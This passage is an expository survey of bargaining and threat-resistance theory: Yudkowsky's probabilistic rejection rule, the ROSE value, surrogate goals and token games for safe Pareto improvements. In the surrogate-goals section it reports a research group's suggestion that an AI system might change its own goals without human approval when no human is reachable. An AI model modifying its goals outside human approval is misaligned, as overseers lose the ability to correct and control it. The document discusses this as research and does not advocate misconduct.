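In a reply to Yudkowsky, Stuart Armstrong suggested the version without a penalty, in which each agent gets what the other thinks is fair for it. This version wastes the least of those in the table, but A loses nothing by exaggerating. If A claims that 90 is fair, it still gets 50, while B gets only 10. Yudkowsky objects that if even a few agents gave in to such claims, it would be worthwhile for everyone to claim 90. Two agents who both claimed 90 would allow each other only 10 units each and waste the other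 80. Even a small penalty gives agents a reason not to exaggerate, as long as few enough others give in.

Another reader suggested giving the unused units to a third agent, so that nothing is lost. The reader recognised that the third agent would then have a reason to bribe A or B to disagree.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) extends Yudkowsky's idea to any number of players. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. From the outcomes that are in every player's set, the players choose one that can't be improved for one player without hurting another. The post proves that such an outcome exists if every player always has an acceptable response to what the others do and these responses satisfy a continuity condition. In one example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 1 each from full cooperation and 0 each from mutual defection. Each thinks it deserves 1.1 and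 the other deserves 0.8. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit, each ends up with about 0.77.

Agents could also be flexible about which rule they follow. Stastny and colleagues built programs that can follow several rules and look for one the other side also accepts, which significantly increased cooperation in their experiments. But if A knows that B will accept either the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, A can insist on whichever gives it more. The researchers consider this a fundamental tradeoff, since an agent that can cooperate with more kinds of partner is also easier to exploit.

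### How often people refuse

The table compares Yudkowsky's rule with one set of acceptance rates that the wiki page gives for people playing the ultimatum game. The proposer divides $10, and the third column shows the amount the proposer keeps multiplied by people's acceptance rate.

| Offer to responder | People accept | Proposer expects | Rule accepts just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | always accepts |
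| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 83% |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 71% |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 63% |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 56% |

People therefore refuse low offers much more often than the rule requires. The page suggests that this could make sense if some responders are softer than others. Suppose most responders accept $3 70 percent of the time, which earns the proposer $4.90 on average, but soft responders accept it 90 percent of the time, which earns $6.30. If more than 1 responder in 14 is soft, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better by offering $3 than $5.

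Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, discusses a harsher rule proposed by a reader: accept any fraction of the money with a probability equal to that fraction. A responder would then accept $3 only 30 percent of the time, and offering $3 would be profitable only if more than 69 percent of responders were soft in the sense above. But an ordinary responder offered $3 would get only $0.90 on average, compared with almost $2.15 under Yudkowsky's rule. Samin prefers Yudkowsky's rule because no other rule lets responders accept more often without making greedy offers profitable. This holds only if nearly everyone follows Yudkowsky's rule.

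### Binding oneself to a lottery

As with any refusal, B will be tempted to back down if the result of its lottery is to reject a final offer. The rule therefore requires a device that commits B to the result, and A must know about it before making the offer.

A also has to know the probability that B will accept. In a single negotiation, A sees only whether B accepts, so it can't tell whether B's policy is to accept 75 percent of the time or always. Samin suggests that negotiators publish statistics on how they have acted in similar situations. Programs that can read each other's code could instead check the policy directly and use a shared lottery, as in the commitment folk theorem.

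Some decision theorists think a sufficiently rational agent wouldn't need a device. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges a choice by what it causes, so B should accept anything above zero. Logical decision theory, which Yudkowsky favours, also counts how B's way of deciding affects A's predictions about B. If A can predict that B would refuse a quarter of the time, B has a reason to do so. But according to the wiki page, nobody has formally derived the rule from such a theory.

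Repeated offers create another difficulty. Suppose A first demands 90 units, B accepts half the time, and A proposes an equal split whenever B refuses. On average, A then gets 70 units and B gets 30. Samin's answer is for B to reject the first offer, explain the policy, and treat the next offer as final. A reader objected that A might have a good reason to return with a better offer, for example because its alternative turned out worse than expected. If B always refuses to reopen talks, it will lose some good deals, but B often can't tell whether A has new information or is using a tactic.

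### Where the standard comes from

The rule protects any standard B uses, even a greedy one. Suppose B decides that A deserves only 10 units and accepts any larger demand D with a probability just below 10/D. If A cares only about units, A would do best to offer B 90.

A can protect itself with the same rule. If A thinks 50 is fair for B and B demands 90, A can accept less than 56 percent of the time, so that B gets less than 50 on average. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent gains nothing by claiming more than others consider fair and loses by claiming less.

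This gives each agent a reason to adopt a standard that others share, but it doesn't determine which one. If everyone believed that whoever makes the offer deserves 80 units, the rule would enforce that division just as well. Yudkowsky's 2013 post explicitly assumes that the agents already have some definition of fairness.

What an agent sincerely considers fair can also depend on which side it is on. In *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026), participants bargained as entrepreneurs or investors and then reported what they considered fair. Agreements were between 5.8 and 13.1 points below what entrepreneurs considered fair, but did not differ significantly from what investors considered fair. Participants answered after bargaining, so the results may have influenced their answers. Still, if both sides had used Yudkowsky's rule with these standards,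 they would have lost some deals without anyone acting in bad faith.

### Giving in to threats

Samin applies the rule to threats as well as unfair offers. The target works out what the threatener would get from a fair outcome, then gives in just rarely enough that making the threat yields less than that on average.

In the previous section's game of Chicken, if A commits to daring, it does worse than it would by accepting a fair coin toss whenever B swerves less than about 86 percent of the time. At that rate, B's expected payoff is about −0.4, compared with 1 if it always swerved and −9 if it never did. In Samin's own version, each driver loses 100 in a crash, and B can swerve 97 percent of the time and still deter A. The more the threatener would lose if the harm occurred, the less often the target has to refuse.

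The rule helps much less when the threatener loses little by carrying out the threat. Suppose A threatens to give up 5 units to destroy 30 of B's unless B pays 10, and a fair outcome would give A nothing. To keep the threat unprofitable, B must pay less than a third of the time, and B expects to lose about 23 units if A has already committed to the threat. If A could destroy the 30 units without losing anything, any chance that B would pay would make the threat profitable, so B could never pay. Samin also advises never paying when the target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs.

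This policy doesn't apply to warnings. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments is protecting its own interests, so refusing to pay doesn't make repossession less likely. A reader raised this case, and Samin agreed that the policy shouldn't cover it.

### Demanders that B cannot influence

All these calculations assume that A chooses its demand in response to B's policy. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) considers this assumption the main weakness of the approach, because A might commit to a high demand whatever B's policy is, as in a commitment race.

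B still loses less against such opponents by following the rule than by refusing outright. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison, that some of B's opponents have committed to demanding 80 units and the rest will split equally. B expects about 12.5 units from each greedy opponent under the rule, compared with 20 from yielding and nothing from refusing. So the rule is better than yielding if it reduces the number of greedy opponents by more than 20 percent, while outright refusal has to reduce it by more than 40 percent. But refusal is a stronger deterrent, because under the rule an opponent that demands 80 does almost as well as one that asks for 50.

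Some demands come from sources that no policy could influence. A driver swerves to avoid a falling boulder, because refusing to swerve wouldn't prevent other boulders from falling. A reader of Samin's post pointed out that this gives agents an incentive to appear equally impossible to influence. For example, a company can send an employee who has no authority to change its offer.

Samin replies that B should consider where the demand came from. If someone created the boulder, or turned into one, because they expected others to swerve, B should treat it as a threat. The wiki page similarly distinguishes between a robot that someone designed to demand $9 and a field that happens to yield little grain. People seem to make a related distinction in the ultimatum game, since they accept $2 far more often when they know the proposer couldn't have offered more.

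These cases are hard to tell apart. If B mistakes an unavoidable offer of 33.3 units for a tactic and refuses it a quarter of the time, it loses about 8 units on average for nothing. If B mistakes a tactic for an unavoidable offer and accepts it, it rewards whoever disguised the demand.

DiGiovanni raises a related problem for graded fallbacks. Suppose A expects B to back down if they have no fallback. If A agreed to one, B would be protected from the worst outcome and might demand more, so A refuses. B could promise not to raise its demand if A agrees, but A would have to verify what B would have demanded otherwise, which is harder than verifying an ordinary commitment.

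The wiki page offers a more hopeful argument. Programs that read each other can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, so rational agents might also find a stable way to divide gains. DiGiovanni replies that the agents in a prisoner's dilemma typically agree on the outcome they want and only need a way to secure it, whereas bargainers disagree about the outcome itself. He still expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more opponents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. But he objects to assuming that they will all adopt the same policy, especially if they have to commit before they can communicate.

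## Division rules that give no reward for threats

The coco value rewards A for being able to harm B because it starts from a contest in which each side maximises its lead over the other. The pseudonymous blogger Diffractor has tried to build division rules with a different starting point. The main proposal, the ROSE value, appeared on the discussion site LessWrong in about 2022, without peer review.

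### Fallbacks that each side would carry out

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* proposes a rule under which the agents still divide equally whatever they gain over a fallback, but each agent's fallback action must be its best response to the other's if negotiations fail. Suppose the agents are dividing 100 units, and A can destroy 40 of B's units by giving up 10 of its own. Without a deal, A does better to leave B's units alone, so the fallback is (0, 0) and each agent gets 50. Under the coco value, A would get 65 and B would get 35.

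A fallback of this kind is a Nash equilibrium, but the post recommends the wider class of correlated equilibria. In these, each agent acts on a shared random signal, and neither gains by deviating as long as the other follows it. The coin toss in Chicken is an example. Computers can find a correlated equilibrium quickly, whereas Nash equilibria can be very hard to compute. Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, which makes the set easier to analyse.

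It also means that most games with more than one such fallback have infinitely many. In Chicken, A could propose the fallback in which A dares and B swerves, which gives A 5 and B 1, and B could propose the reverse. The agents can never get more than 6 in total, so neither fallback leaves any gain to divide. If they can pay each other, the rule therefore allows any division from (5, 1) to (1, 5), and they have to bargain over the fallback instead. The coco value gives each agent 3, but it starts from a crash, which neither agent would want to carry out.

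The same difficulty arises when an agent loses nothing by harming another. If A could destroy B's 40 units this way, it would have no preference between destroying them and leaving them intact. Both choices would be equilibria, and A's share could be anything from 50 to 70. If A came to enjoy the destruction even slightly, destroying the units would be the only equilibrium. A commenter pointed out that agents therefore have a reason to change their preferences before they bargain, though the commenter thought this a weak objection because the coco value doesn't reward honesty either.

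Another commenter suggested bargaining over the fallback first and repeating this until the disagreement becomes too small to matter. Nobody has shown that repetition would shrink the disagreement. With more than two players, it is also unclear what a team could get on its own, since that depends on whether the others form a rival team or act separately. The post calls the proposal "a fairly dissatisfying solution".

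### When one agent acts and the other pays

Diffractor derives the ROSE value from a simpler case, in which Bob chooses an action and Alice can only pay him. Suppose one action gives Alice 10 and Bob 40, and another gives Alice 70 and Bob 30. Without a payment, Bob would choose the first. The second produces a total of 100 instead of 50, so Alice can offer him 10 to choose it, plus a trivial amount to break the tie. Alice ends up with 60 and Bob with 40.

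In general, the ROSE value in this case is

Bob's value = Bob's highest payoff from any of his actions,

Alice's value = largest joint total − Bob's highest payoff.

Now suppose Bob gains a harmful option that gives Alice −60 and him 35. He wouldn't choose it for its own sake, and it doesn't increase the largest total, so the ROSE value stays the same. But it increases Bob's largest lead over Alice from 30 to 95, which lowers her coco value from (100 − 30)/2 = 35 to (100 − 95)/2 = 2.5.

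| Bob's options (Alice's payoff first) | Coco value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 40), (70, 30) | 35 / 65 | 60 / 40 |
| (10, 40), (70, 30), (−60, 35) | 2.5 / 97.5 | 60 / 40 |

A more obvious rule starts from Bob's favourite action and divides the gains from there equally. A best-response fallback amounts to this when only Bob can act. The rule gives Alice 35 and Bob 65 with or without the harmful option, but only because Bob slightly prefers (10, 40) to that option. A small change in his preferences that raised his payoff from the harmful option to just over 40 would make it his favourite and reduce Alice's share from 35 to about 0.

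The ROSE value has no such jump. If the harmful option were worth 41 to Bob, he would get 41 and Alice would get 59. Alice would have to compensate Bob for giving up something he enjoys, but the amount wouldn't depend on how badly that option would hurt her.

### Why five axioms lead to this division

In this case, the ROSE value is the only rule that satisfies five axioms:

- Neither agent gets less than its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself.
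- The agents reach the largest joint total.
- Giving Bob an action that merely duplicates what he can already do changes nothing.
- Bob never does worse by gaining an action, or better by losing one.
- Free buttons that destroy an agent's payoff, and that Bob can press alongside any action, change nothing.

The last axiom is called threat resistance. The proof starts with an easier game and builds up to Bob's original options. We can follow the steps with the numbers above.

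1. Suppose Bob has only two options, (70, 30) and a special button that gives (60, 40). Bob can guarantee himself 40 by pressing the button, and Alice gets at least 60 whatever he does. Since the total can't exceed 100, the division must be (60, 40).
2. Give Bob free buttons that destroy Alice's payoff or his own, up to some large amount. By threat resistance, the division stays at (60, 40).
3. Give Bob back the actions (10, 40) and (−60, 35). He could already produce the same payoffs by pressing the special button and then destroying 50 of Alice's payoff, or 120 of hers and 5 of his own. The two actions are therefore duplicates, and the division doesn't change.
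4. Take away the special button and the destructive ones, so that Bob has exactly his original actions. He can't do better than before, because he has only lost options. He can't do worse either, because (10, 40) still guarantees him 40. Bob gets 40, and efficiency gives Alice the other 60.

The same steps work for any set of actions, because none of them gives Bob more than his highest payoff.

The coco value satisfies the other four axioms, so the choice between the two rules depends entirely on threat resistance. That axiom applies not only to pointless harm but also, in step 3, to (10, 40), the action Bob would choose purely for his own benefit. The proof treats this action as if Bob had started from (60, 40) and then hurt Alice. Someone who thinks Bob deserves part of the gain from switching to (70, 30) could therefore reject the axiom. Diffractor found only one other rule for this case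 that resists threats without sudden jumps, and under that rule having more options could leave Bob worse off.

### The baker's objection

A reader objected that the ROSE value would ruin an honest baker. Suppose Bob has already baked some bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. He gets nothing from either action, so the ROSE value has Alice pay him a cent, even if the bread is worth $5 to her. Bob has already paid for the ingredients, so he loses money. The coco value would give each of them $2.50.

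The reader's solution is to agree on a price before baking. If the ingredients cost $1 and Alice knows she will want the bread, she commits to paying $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want it, she can commit to paying $1.01 whether or not she takes the bread, or $2.02 only if she takes it. Bob covers his costs but makes only a cent on average, however much Alice values the bread.

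Kalai and Kalai defend rewarding extra options with an example in which A can give up $1 to provide B with $3. B pays A $2 under the coco value but only $1 under the ROSE value, which just replaces what A gave up. Under the ROSE value, A therefore gains nothing by revealing that it can help, just as it gains nothing by revealing that it can do harm.

The division also depends on how we describe the sale. If a trade happens only when both sides accept the same price, the ROSE value divides the gain equally. A widget worth $5 to its owner and $13 to a buyer then sells for $9. The owner gets more than the baker because the owner can refuse to sell at a low price, whereas the baker can only give the bread away or waste it.

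### When both agents can act

ROSE stands for Random-Order Surplus Extraction. In the general two-player case, we imagine tossing a coin to decide who goes first. If A goes first, it commits to an action, or to a random mixture of actions, and expects B to respond selfishly. A then pays B just enough to choose the response that is best for the two of them together, and keeps the rest. The most A can extract is

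E_A = the largest value, over all of A's plans, of (best joint total given the plan − B's best payoff given the plan).

B accepts this but points out that they might do better still if A changed its plan. It guarantees A its E_A, and they choose the actions that produce M, the largest joint total in the whole game. B keeps the remaining M − E_A. If B goes first, the roles are reversed. Averaging the two cases gives

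A's ROSE value = (M + E_A − E_B)/2.

The formula has the same form as the coco value, but it replaces A's lead in a contest with the difference in what the agents can extract.

In the earlier hot-dog seller example, M is $680. If A goes first, it commits to the beach. B would earn $100 by joining it and $80 at the airport, so A pays B $20 to go to the airport and keeps $580. If B goes first, it also commits to the beach. A would earn $300 at the beach and $240 at the airport, but their combined earnings are higher if A goes to the airport. B therefore pays A $60 and keeps $140. The ROSE value is $560 for A and $120 for B.

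The coco value gives them $440 and $240. The weaker seller gets much less under ROSE even though nobody has made a threat, so a rule that ignores threats doesn't necessarily divide the money more equally.

Suppose A can also destroy $150 of B's earnings at no cost. If A does this while committing to the beach, the best joint total and B's best payoff both fall by $150. The difference between them doesn't change, so A can't extract any more. Under the coco value, however, A's lead grows from $200 to $350, and B's share falls from $240 to $165.

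The calculation assumes that the second agent simply responds to the first agent's plan. If B could first commit to a policy for responding to A, it could use that policy to extort A. A could then commit to a policy for responding to B's policies, and so on. Diffractor stops at the lowest level because it seems to be the only one where neither agent tries to extort the other, but agents in a real commitment race may not stop there.

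We also have to assume that the second agent can see the first agent's probabilities but not its final action. Suppose Alice says heads, tails or pass, and Bob says heads or tails. Alice wins 0.5 from Bob if she passes. Otherwise, she wins 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. If the second player could see the first player's choice, Alice would win 0.5 when she went first and 1 when she went second. Bob would lose 0.75 on average across the two orders, although he can limit his average loss to 0.5 by choosing at random if Alice sees only his probabilities.

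Diffractor also interprets the ROSE value as an equal split of the gains over a fallback where each agent uses Yudkowsky's probabilistic rejection to hold the other to what it considers fair. The proof that no other rule would work is less convincing in the general case than in the one-sided case, because Diffractor can adapt the one-sided proof only by using axioms that aren't obvious enough to be satisfying.

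### Threats that still pay

The theorem on threat resistance covers only harms that don't reduce the threatener's own payoff and that reduce the target's payoff by the same amount whatever the target does. It therefore doesn't cover conditional threats, which reduce the target's payoff for some responses but not others.

Suppose A goes to the beach and commits to destroying $150 of B's earnings only if B goes there too. B would then get −$50 at the beach and $80 at the airport, so it goes to the airport without being paid. A saves the $20 it would have paid B and can extract $600. A's ROSE value rises from $560 to $570.

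| Harm A can inflict at no cost | Coco value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 440 / 240 | 560 / 120 |
| $150, wherever B goes | 515 / 165 | 560 / 120 |
| $150, only if B goes to the beach | 515 / 165 | 570 / 110 |
| $1,000, wherever B goes | 940 / −260 | 560 / 120 |
| $1,000, only if B goes to the beach | 600 / 80 | 570 / 110 |

Under ROSE, A gains nothing more by making its conditional threat harsher, because an agent can never extract more than its highest payoff in the original game, which is $600 here. The reward for a threat depends on what the threatener gets when the other side yields, whereas under the coco value it also depends on how bad the threatened harm is.

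If both agents can make ideal conditional threats, the ROSE value becomes an average of the two agents' favourite outcomes. A would extract $600 if it went first, and B would extract $200, its highest payoff, if it went first. Averaging these outcomes would give A $540 and B $140.

Some readers of the proposal questioned whether a rule should resist every conditional threat. One gave the example of a homeowner who can defend their gold against a thief. This defence is a conditional threat because it harms the thief only if the thief tries to steal, but a rule that ignored it would favour theft. Another reader noted that conditional threats are hard to distinguish from conditional rewards, so a better rule would need a baseline like the one that separates threats from offers.

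### When payments are impossible

When agents can't pay each other, they have no common unit for comparing what they can extract. In the ROSE method, we pick a point on the Pareto frontier and use the frontier's slope there as an exchange rate between the agents' payoffs. We then calculate the ROSE values as if the agents could pay each other at that rate. If the result is the point we picked, that point is a ROSE point.

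In a bargaining problem, this happens where both agents fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount, converted at the local exchange rate between their payoffs. It is similar to the equal-sacrifice rule but doesn't require those payoffs to be comparable.

There may be several ROSE points. The set S used earlier to compare the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules has corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0). Its ROSE points are (0.5, 0.83), (0.75, 0.75) and (0.83, 0.5). At (0.5, 0.83), one unit of A's payoff trades for a third of a unit of B's. If A went first, it would take 1 and leave B with 0.67. If B went first, it would take 1 and leave A with 0. The average of these two outcomes is (0.5, 0.83), the starting point.

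All three points are at least as good for both agents as tossing a coin to decide who gets its favourite outcome. But A prefers (0.83, 0.5) and B prefers (0.5, 0.83), so they still have to bargain over which point to choose. Diffractor suggests treating this as a new bargaining problem, in which neither agent can end up worse off than at its least favourite ROSE point. In the example, the new disagreement point would be (0.5, 0.5), and the two outer ROSE points would move to about (0.67, 0.78) and (0.78, 0.67). Another round would bring them even closer together.

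The author hasn't proved that this works in general and isn't sure how to set the disagreement point with more than two players. A reader objected that one obstinate player could still risk the whole deal over the last small difference. The reply was that the other players can at least act so that the obstinate player doesn't gain from it.

A worse disagreement point often doesn't change a ROSE point. Suppose B's disagreement payoff in S falls from 0 to −5. The Nash solution moves from (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0), since B now has much more to lose. The ROSE points don't move, because A still can't get more than 1 from any agreement.

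This protection fails if the disagreement point was limiting how much an agent could demand. Suppose A again commits to destroying 40 of B's units at a cost of 10 if negotiations over the 100 units fail. If the agents can pay each other from what they already own, A's ideal payoff rises from 100 to 140 and B's from 100 to 110. The only ROSE point is then (65, 35), the same division as in Nash's model with threats. The harm is conditional, since B can avoid it by agreeing to a division, so an agreement to use ROSE wouldn't remove A's reason to commit to it.

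### The bomb in the group house

The Shapley value is the usual way to extend a two-player value to larger groups. Players join a team one at a time, and each receives what it adds to the team's value. A player's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all possible joining orders. To calculate a team's value here, we could treat the team and everyone outside it as two large players and use the two-player ROSE formula.

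Diffractor found that this simple extension can give a player less than its maximin payoff. In the example, one of the players in a group house is a bomb that explodes unless someone puts a dollar in it. If it explodes, every player gets 0. If it doesn't, the housemates get much more, but the bomb gets −1 before any payment, so it needs a dollar to do as well as it would by exploding.

If the bomb joins a team when some housemates are already on it and others are not, it reduces the team's value by 1, because the team takes on the cost of keeping it quiet. The bomb avoids this penalty only by joining first or last. With nine housemates, it joins somewhere in between in eight orders out of ten, so its average share is −0.8. The bomb can guarantee itself 0 by exploding, so it rejects the division and explodes, and the housemates lose everything in a dispute over one dollar.

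To fix this, the final version puts individual players in a random order instead of grouping them into two teams. Each player commits in turn, taking into account how little it would have to pay those who come later. Players receive what they add as they join, as in the Shapley value, but what a team can extract now depends on the order of its members. Every player gets at least its maximin payoff, and players still gain nothing from having a free destructive button.

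The calculations quickly become complicated, and the author made a mistake in the four-player formula before correcting it. The author hasn't proved that ROSE points always exist in larger games without payments. The existence theorem for such values requires a condition that ROSE doesn't satisfy.

### Later work

In a later comment, Diffractor reported a new rule that seemed to resist conditional threats, then found that it didn't. In the same comment, Diffractor wrote that another candidate "provably evades" them but that much work remained. Diffractor's posts up to December 2024 don't include a follow-up with that rule or its proof, so the claim is hard to assess.

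*Looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions* (ProgramCrafter, 2024) sketched two variations. One lets players act more than once and averages over different sequences of moves, but doesn't specify how much weight each sequence gets. The other assumes that some value is lost when one player pays another.

Researchers have continued to use threat-based values. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends the coco value to games that move between states. In one three-player example, no team has an effective threat in the game as a whole, yet the extended value gives the players unequal shares. A player who can steer the game towards valuable states gains bargaining power at each step.

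No one appears to have published an independent check of the ROSE proofs or an experiment with people or programs. Even a rule with no remaining flaws would help only if both sides accepted it. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* points out that safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain without leaving either worse off, don't require the agents to agree on what a fair deal is.

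## Agreements that make failed bargaining less costly

Agents who can't agree on a fair division may still agree on a less harmful outcome if bargaining fails. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties avoid a war over a territory by holding a lottery, which gives each the same chance of winning the territory that it would have had in the war.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents play a game that leaves each of them at least as well off, no matter how the original game would have gone. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea for players who send representatives to act for them.

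An agent accepts an ordinary agreement only if it expects to do better with it than without it. In Chicken, for example, an agent that is confident the other will swerve refuses to let a fair coin toss decide who swerves. A safe Pareto improvement replaces each possible outcome with one that is no worse for either agent, so the agents can accept it without estimating how likely each outcome is.

### The same game with milder outcomes

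In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries want the same desert, which contains oil. Each country sends a representative whose judgement it trusts more than its own. A representative can demand the desert or yield it, with or without raising an army. If both demand it with armies, they fight a devastating war. Raising an army is better than not raising one whatever the other side does, so by default both will raise armies.

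The countries could instead tell their representatives to go without an army, choose only between demanding and yielding, and treat two competing demands as if they were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same decision as before. If both would have demanded the desert by default, both still do, but no war follows. Each country gives this instruction only if the other does too, because otherwise the other country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

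The argument assumes that representatives never choose strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some other action whatever the other side does, and that removing these actions doesn't change how the representatives play. It also assumes that representatives play isomorphic games the same way. Two games are isomorphic if we can turn one into the other by relabelling the actions and changing the zero and unit of each agent's payoff scale.

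Sometimes one player can make the improvement alone. Suppose A's robot and B's robot share a resource that B's robot manages. A's robot would gain by stealing from it, so B's robot guards it closely, which slows both robots down. If A commits its robot to not stealing, B's robot no longer needs to guard the resource. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a unilateral improvement.

### Surrogate goals

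A surrogate goal is a new goal that an agent gives its representative so that threats will target something harmless. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) cites Baumann's 2017 essay on the idea, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

Suppose A threatens to spend 5 units to destroy 30 of B's unless B pays 10, and B would pay 60 percent of the time. B then loses 18 units on average, 6 in payments and 12 in damage. To reduce this loss, B hands its bargaining to a program before any threat arrives. The program tries to protect B's units, but it ranks the deletion of a certain worthless picture as slightly worse than the loss of 30 units.

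If A also loses 5 units by deleting the picture, A does slightly better by threatening the picture. The program pays about as often as B would have, so A still gains about 4 units on average. But when the program refuses, B loses only a picture, so B's average loss falls from 18 units to about 6.

The surrogate goal therefore protects B from the damage but not from the extortion. It also works only if A believes that the program cares about the picture. If A suspects that the program will ignore threats against the picture, A will threaten B's units instead.

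The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, lists simulated conflict as another example. The agents bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war. The group cites single combat between champions as a historical precedent. In both methods the agents keep their original demands, so neither side gains bargaining power.

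Other safety rules could prevent an agent from using a surrogate goal. For example, developers might forbid an AI system from changing its goals without human approval. The group suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach a human, because the rule could otherwise block the change when it matters most.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

To trust a surrogate goal, others have to know how the representative makes decisions. This may be possible if the representative is a program, but it is much harder if it is a person. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore look for improvements that rely only on promises others can check afterwards from the agents' actions. Courts can enforce such promises, and agents who care about their reputations have a reason to keep them.

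The simplest promise is to disarm, which means giving up certain actions. But deciding whether a game has a disarmament that is safe for everyone is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games.

A more flexible method is a token game. Each agent secretly writes down a choice, and both reveal them at the same time. The choices matter only because the agents have promised in advance how they will act in the real game after each pair of choices. Computers can quickly check whether a game allows such an improvement if the agents may use lotteries.

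If agents can also prove what they would have done by default, they can agree to replace only the bad outcomes. For example, two drivers who prove that neither would have swerved could both swerve instead. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such an improvement exists whenever default play could end in an outcome that the agents could improve on. But it is hard for an agent to prove what it would have done, especially if its choice already took the replacement into account.

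### A token game for Chicken

Sauerberg and Oesterheld later extended token games to agents who can pay each other. Their example is the game of Chicken from the section on conditional commitments, except that B can also concede, which gives A 8 and B 0.

| | B dares | B swerves | B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9 / −9 | 5 / 1 | 8 / 0 |
| A swerves | 1 / 5 | 3 / 3 | 8 / 0 |

B would never concede by default, since swerving always gives it more. But conceding produces a total payoff of 8, while the other outcomes produce at most 6. The agents can share this larger total if A promises to compensate B for conceding.

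In the token game, each agent writes down "dare" or "swerve". The agents then act as follows.

| Choices on paper | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 / −9 | −2 / −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| A dares, B swerves | 5 / 1 | 5 / 3 | B concedes and A pays B 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1 / 5 | 3 / 5 | B concedes and A pays B 5 |
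| Both swerve | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | B concedes and A pays B 4 |

Every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, halfway between v and 5, so a payoff of 5 stays the same and all the others rise. The −2 is an average, because the lottery still leads to a crash 5 times in 12.

Suppose each agent is 95 percent sure that the other will swerve. Each expects 4.3 from daring in the original game, so both would reject a coin toss worth 3. But each expects 4.65 from daring in the token game, so both would agree to play that game. If both then dare, each gets −2 on average instead of −9.

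### Why the incentives have to stay the same

An agreement that removes all risk of a crash may be unacceptable to one of the agents. For example, the agents could promise that if both write "dare", B will concede and A will pay it 4, so that each gets 4. Daring would then be better than swerving whatever the other agent did, so both would dare and each would get 4. An agent that expected to get 5 by daring in the original game would therefore refuse to take part.

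A smaller change can also alter what the agents do. In the original game, an agent does better by daring if it thinks the other's probability of daring is below one-sixth. The token game has the same threshold. If two daring agents each got 0 instead of −2, the threshold would rise to one-quarter, so some agents who would have swerved would now dare.

The new payoffs avoid this because they change only the zero and unit of each agent's scale. That doesn't affect the agent's preferences between gambles, so each agent has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before.

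This requirement can rule out a change that both agents would prefer. In plain Chicken, without the option to concede, the payoffs are (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5) unless both agents dare and crash. The agents can't improve any of these outcomes for one side without hurting the other, so the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 must all stay the same. A change of scale that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves every payoff unchanged, including the −9 for a crash, so the agents can't make the crash milder in this way.

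Token games can also work without payments. In the 2025 paper, two countries dispute a seaway, and each can assert its claim with its navy or by announcement. If only one uses its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 2, and if both do, each gets −10. Each country could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's waters, but it never does so by default because claiming only the disputed part always gives it more. If both claim the whole seaway and only one uses its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1.

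The countries can turn each payoff v into 0.6v + 2 by mixing these outcomes. For example, they can replace (5, 0) with (5, 2) by choosing (8, −1) two-thirds of the time and (−1, 8) otherwise. The same formula makes war −4 for each side, which the countries can produce by fighting half the time and settling at (2, 2) otherwise. The paper's table gives −5.5 for war, but this doesn't fit the formula and would make countries less willing to use their navies than in the original game.

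### Burning money, payments and outside bets

Burning money, which means destroying some of one's own payoff, can make an improvement possible when one agent's payoffs have to stay the same. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, the default outcomes include (6, 2), which no available outcome improves on. Because B's other payoffs lie both above and below 2, any change of scale that kept 2 fixed would lower some of them, so B's scale has to stay the same.

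The agents can still improve each of A's payoffs by moving it halfway to 6, which turns an outcome of (4, 0) into (5, 0). To produce (5, 0), they play another outcome worth (5, 5), and B destroys its 5 units. If B kept them, the choices that lead to this outcome would be more attractive to it than before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in two-player games where an ordinary token game offers no improvement, burning money can help only one of the agents.

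Payments can help even if neither agent has a dominated action. Suppose that in plain Chicken, A gets 6 instead of 5 when it dares and B swerves. Their total payoff is then 7 in that outcome and 6 or less in all the others. A payment agreement can turn each of A's payoffs v into 0.8v + 1.2 and leave B's unchanged. A's payoff from a crash then rises from −9 to −6, while B neither gains nor loses by agreeing.

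Another method is for the agents to pay an outsider when bargaining fails. In plain Chicken, the agents could promise never to crash and to play an outcome worth 6 in total, whatever they write down. If both write "dare", they pay the outsider 24 units, which lowers their combined payoff from 6 to −18 and leaves each with −9, as in the original game. Before the game, the agents sell the outsider the right to receive the 24 units in that case, and they split the price.

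If the buyer expects each agent to dare with probability one-sixth, both will dare one time in 36, so the right is worth two-thirds of a unit. Each agent gains a third of a unit whatever happens. This is the reverse of ordinary insurance, because the agents receive a small sum at the start and pay if things go badly.

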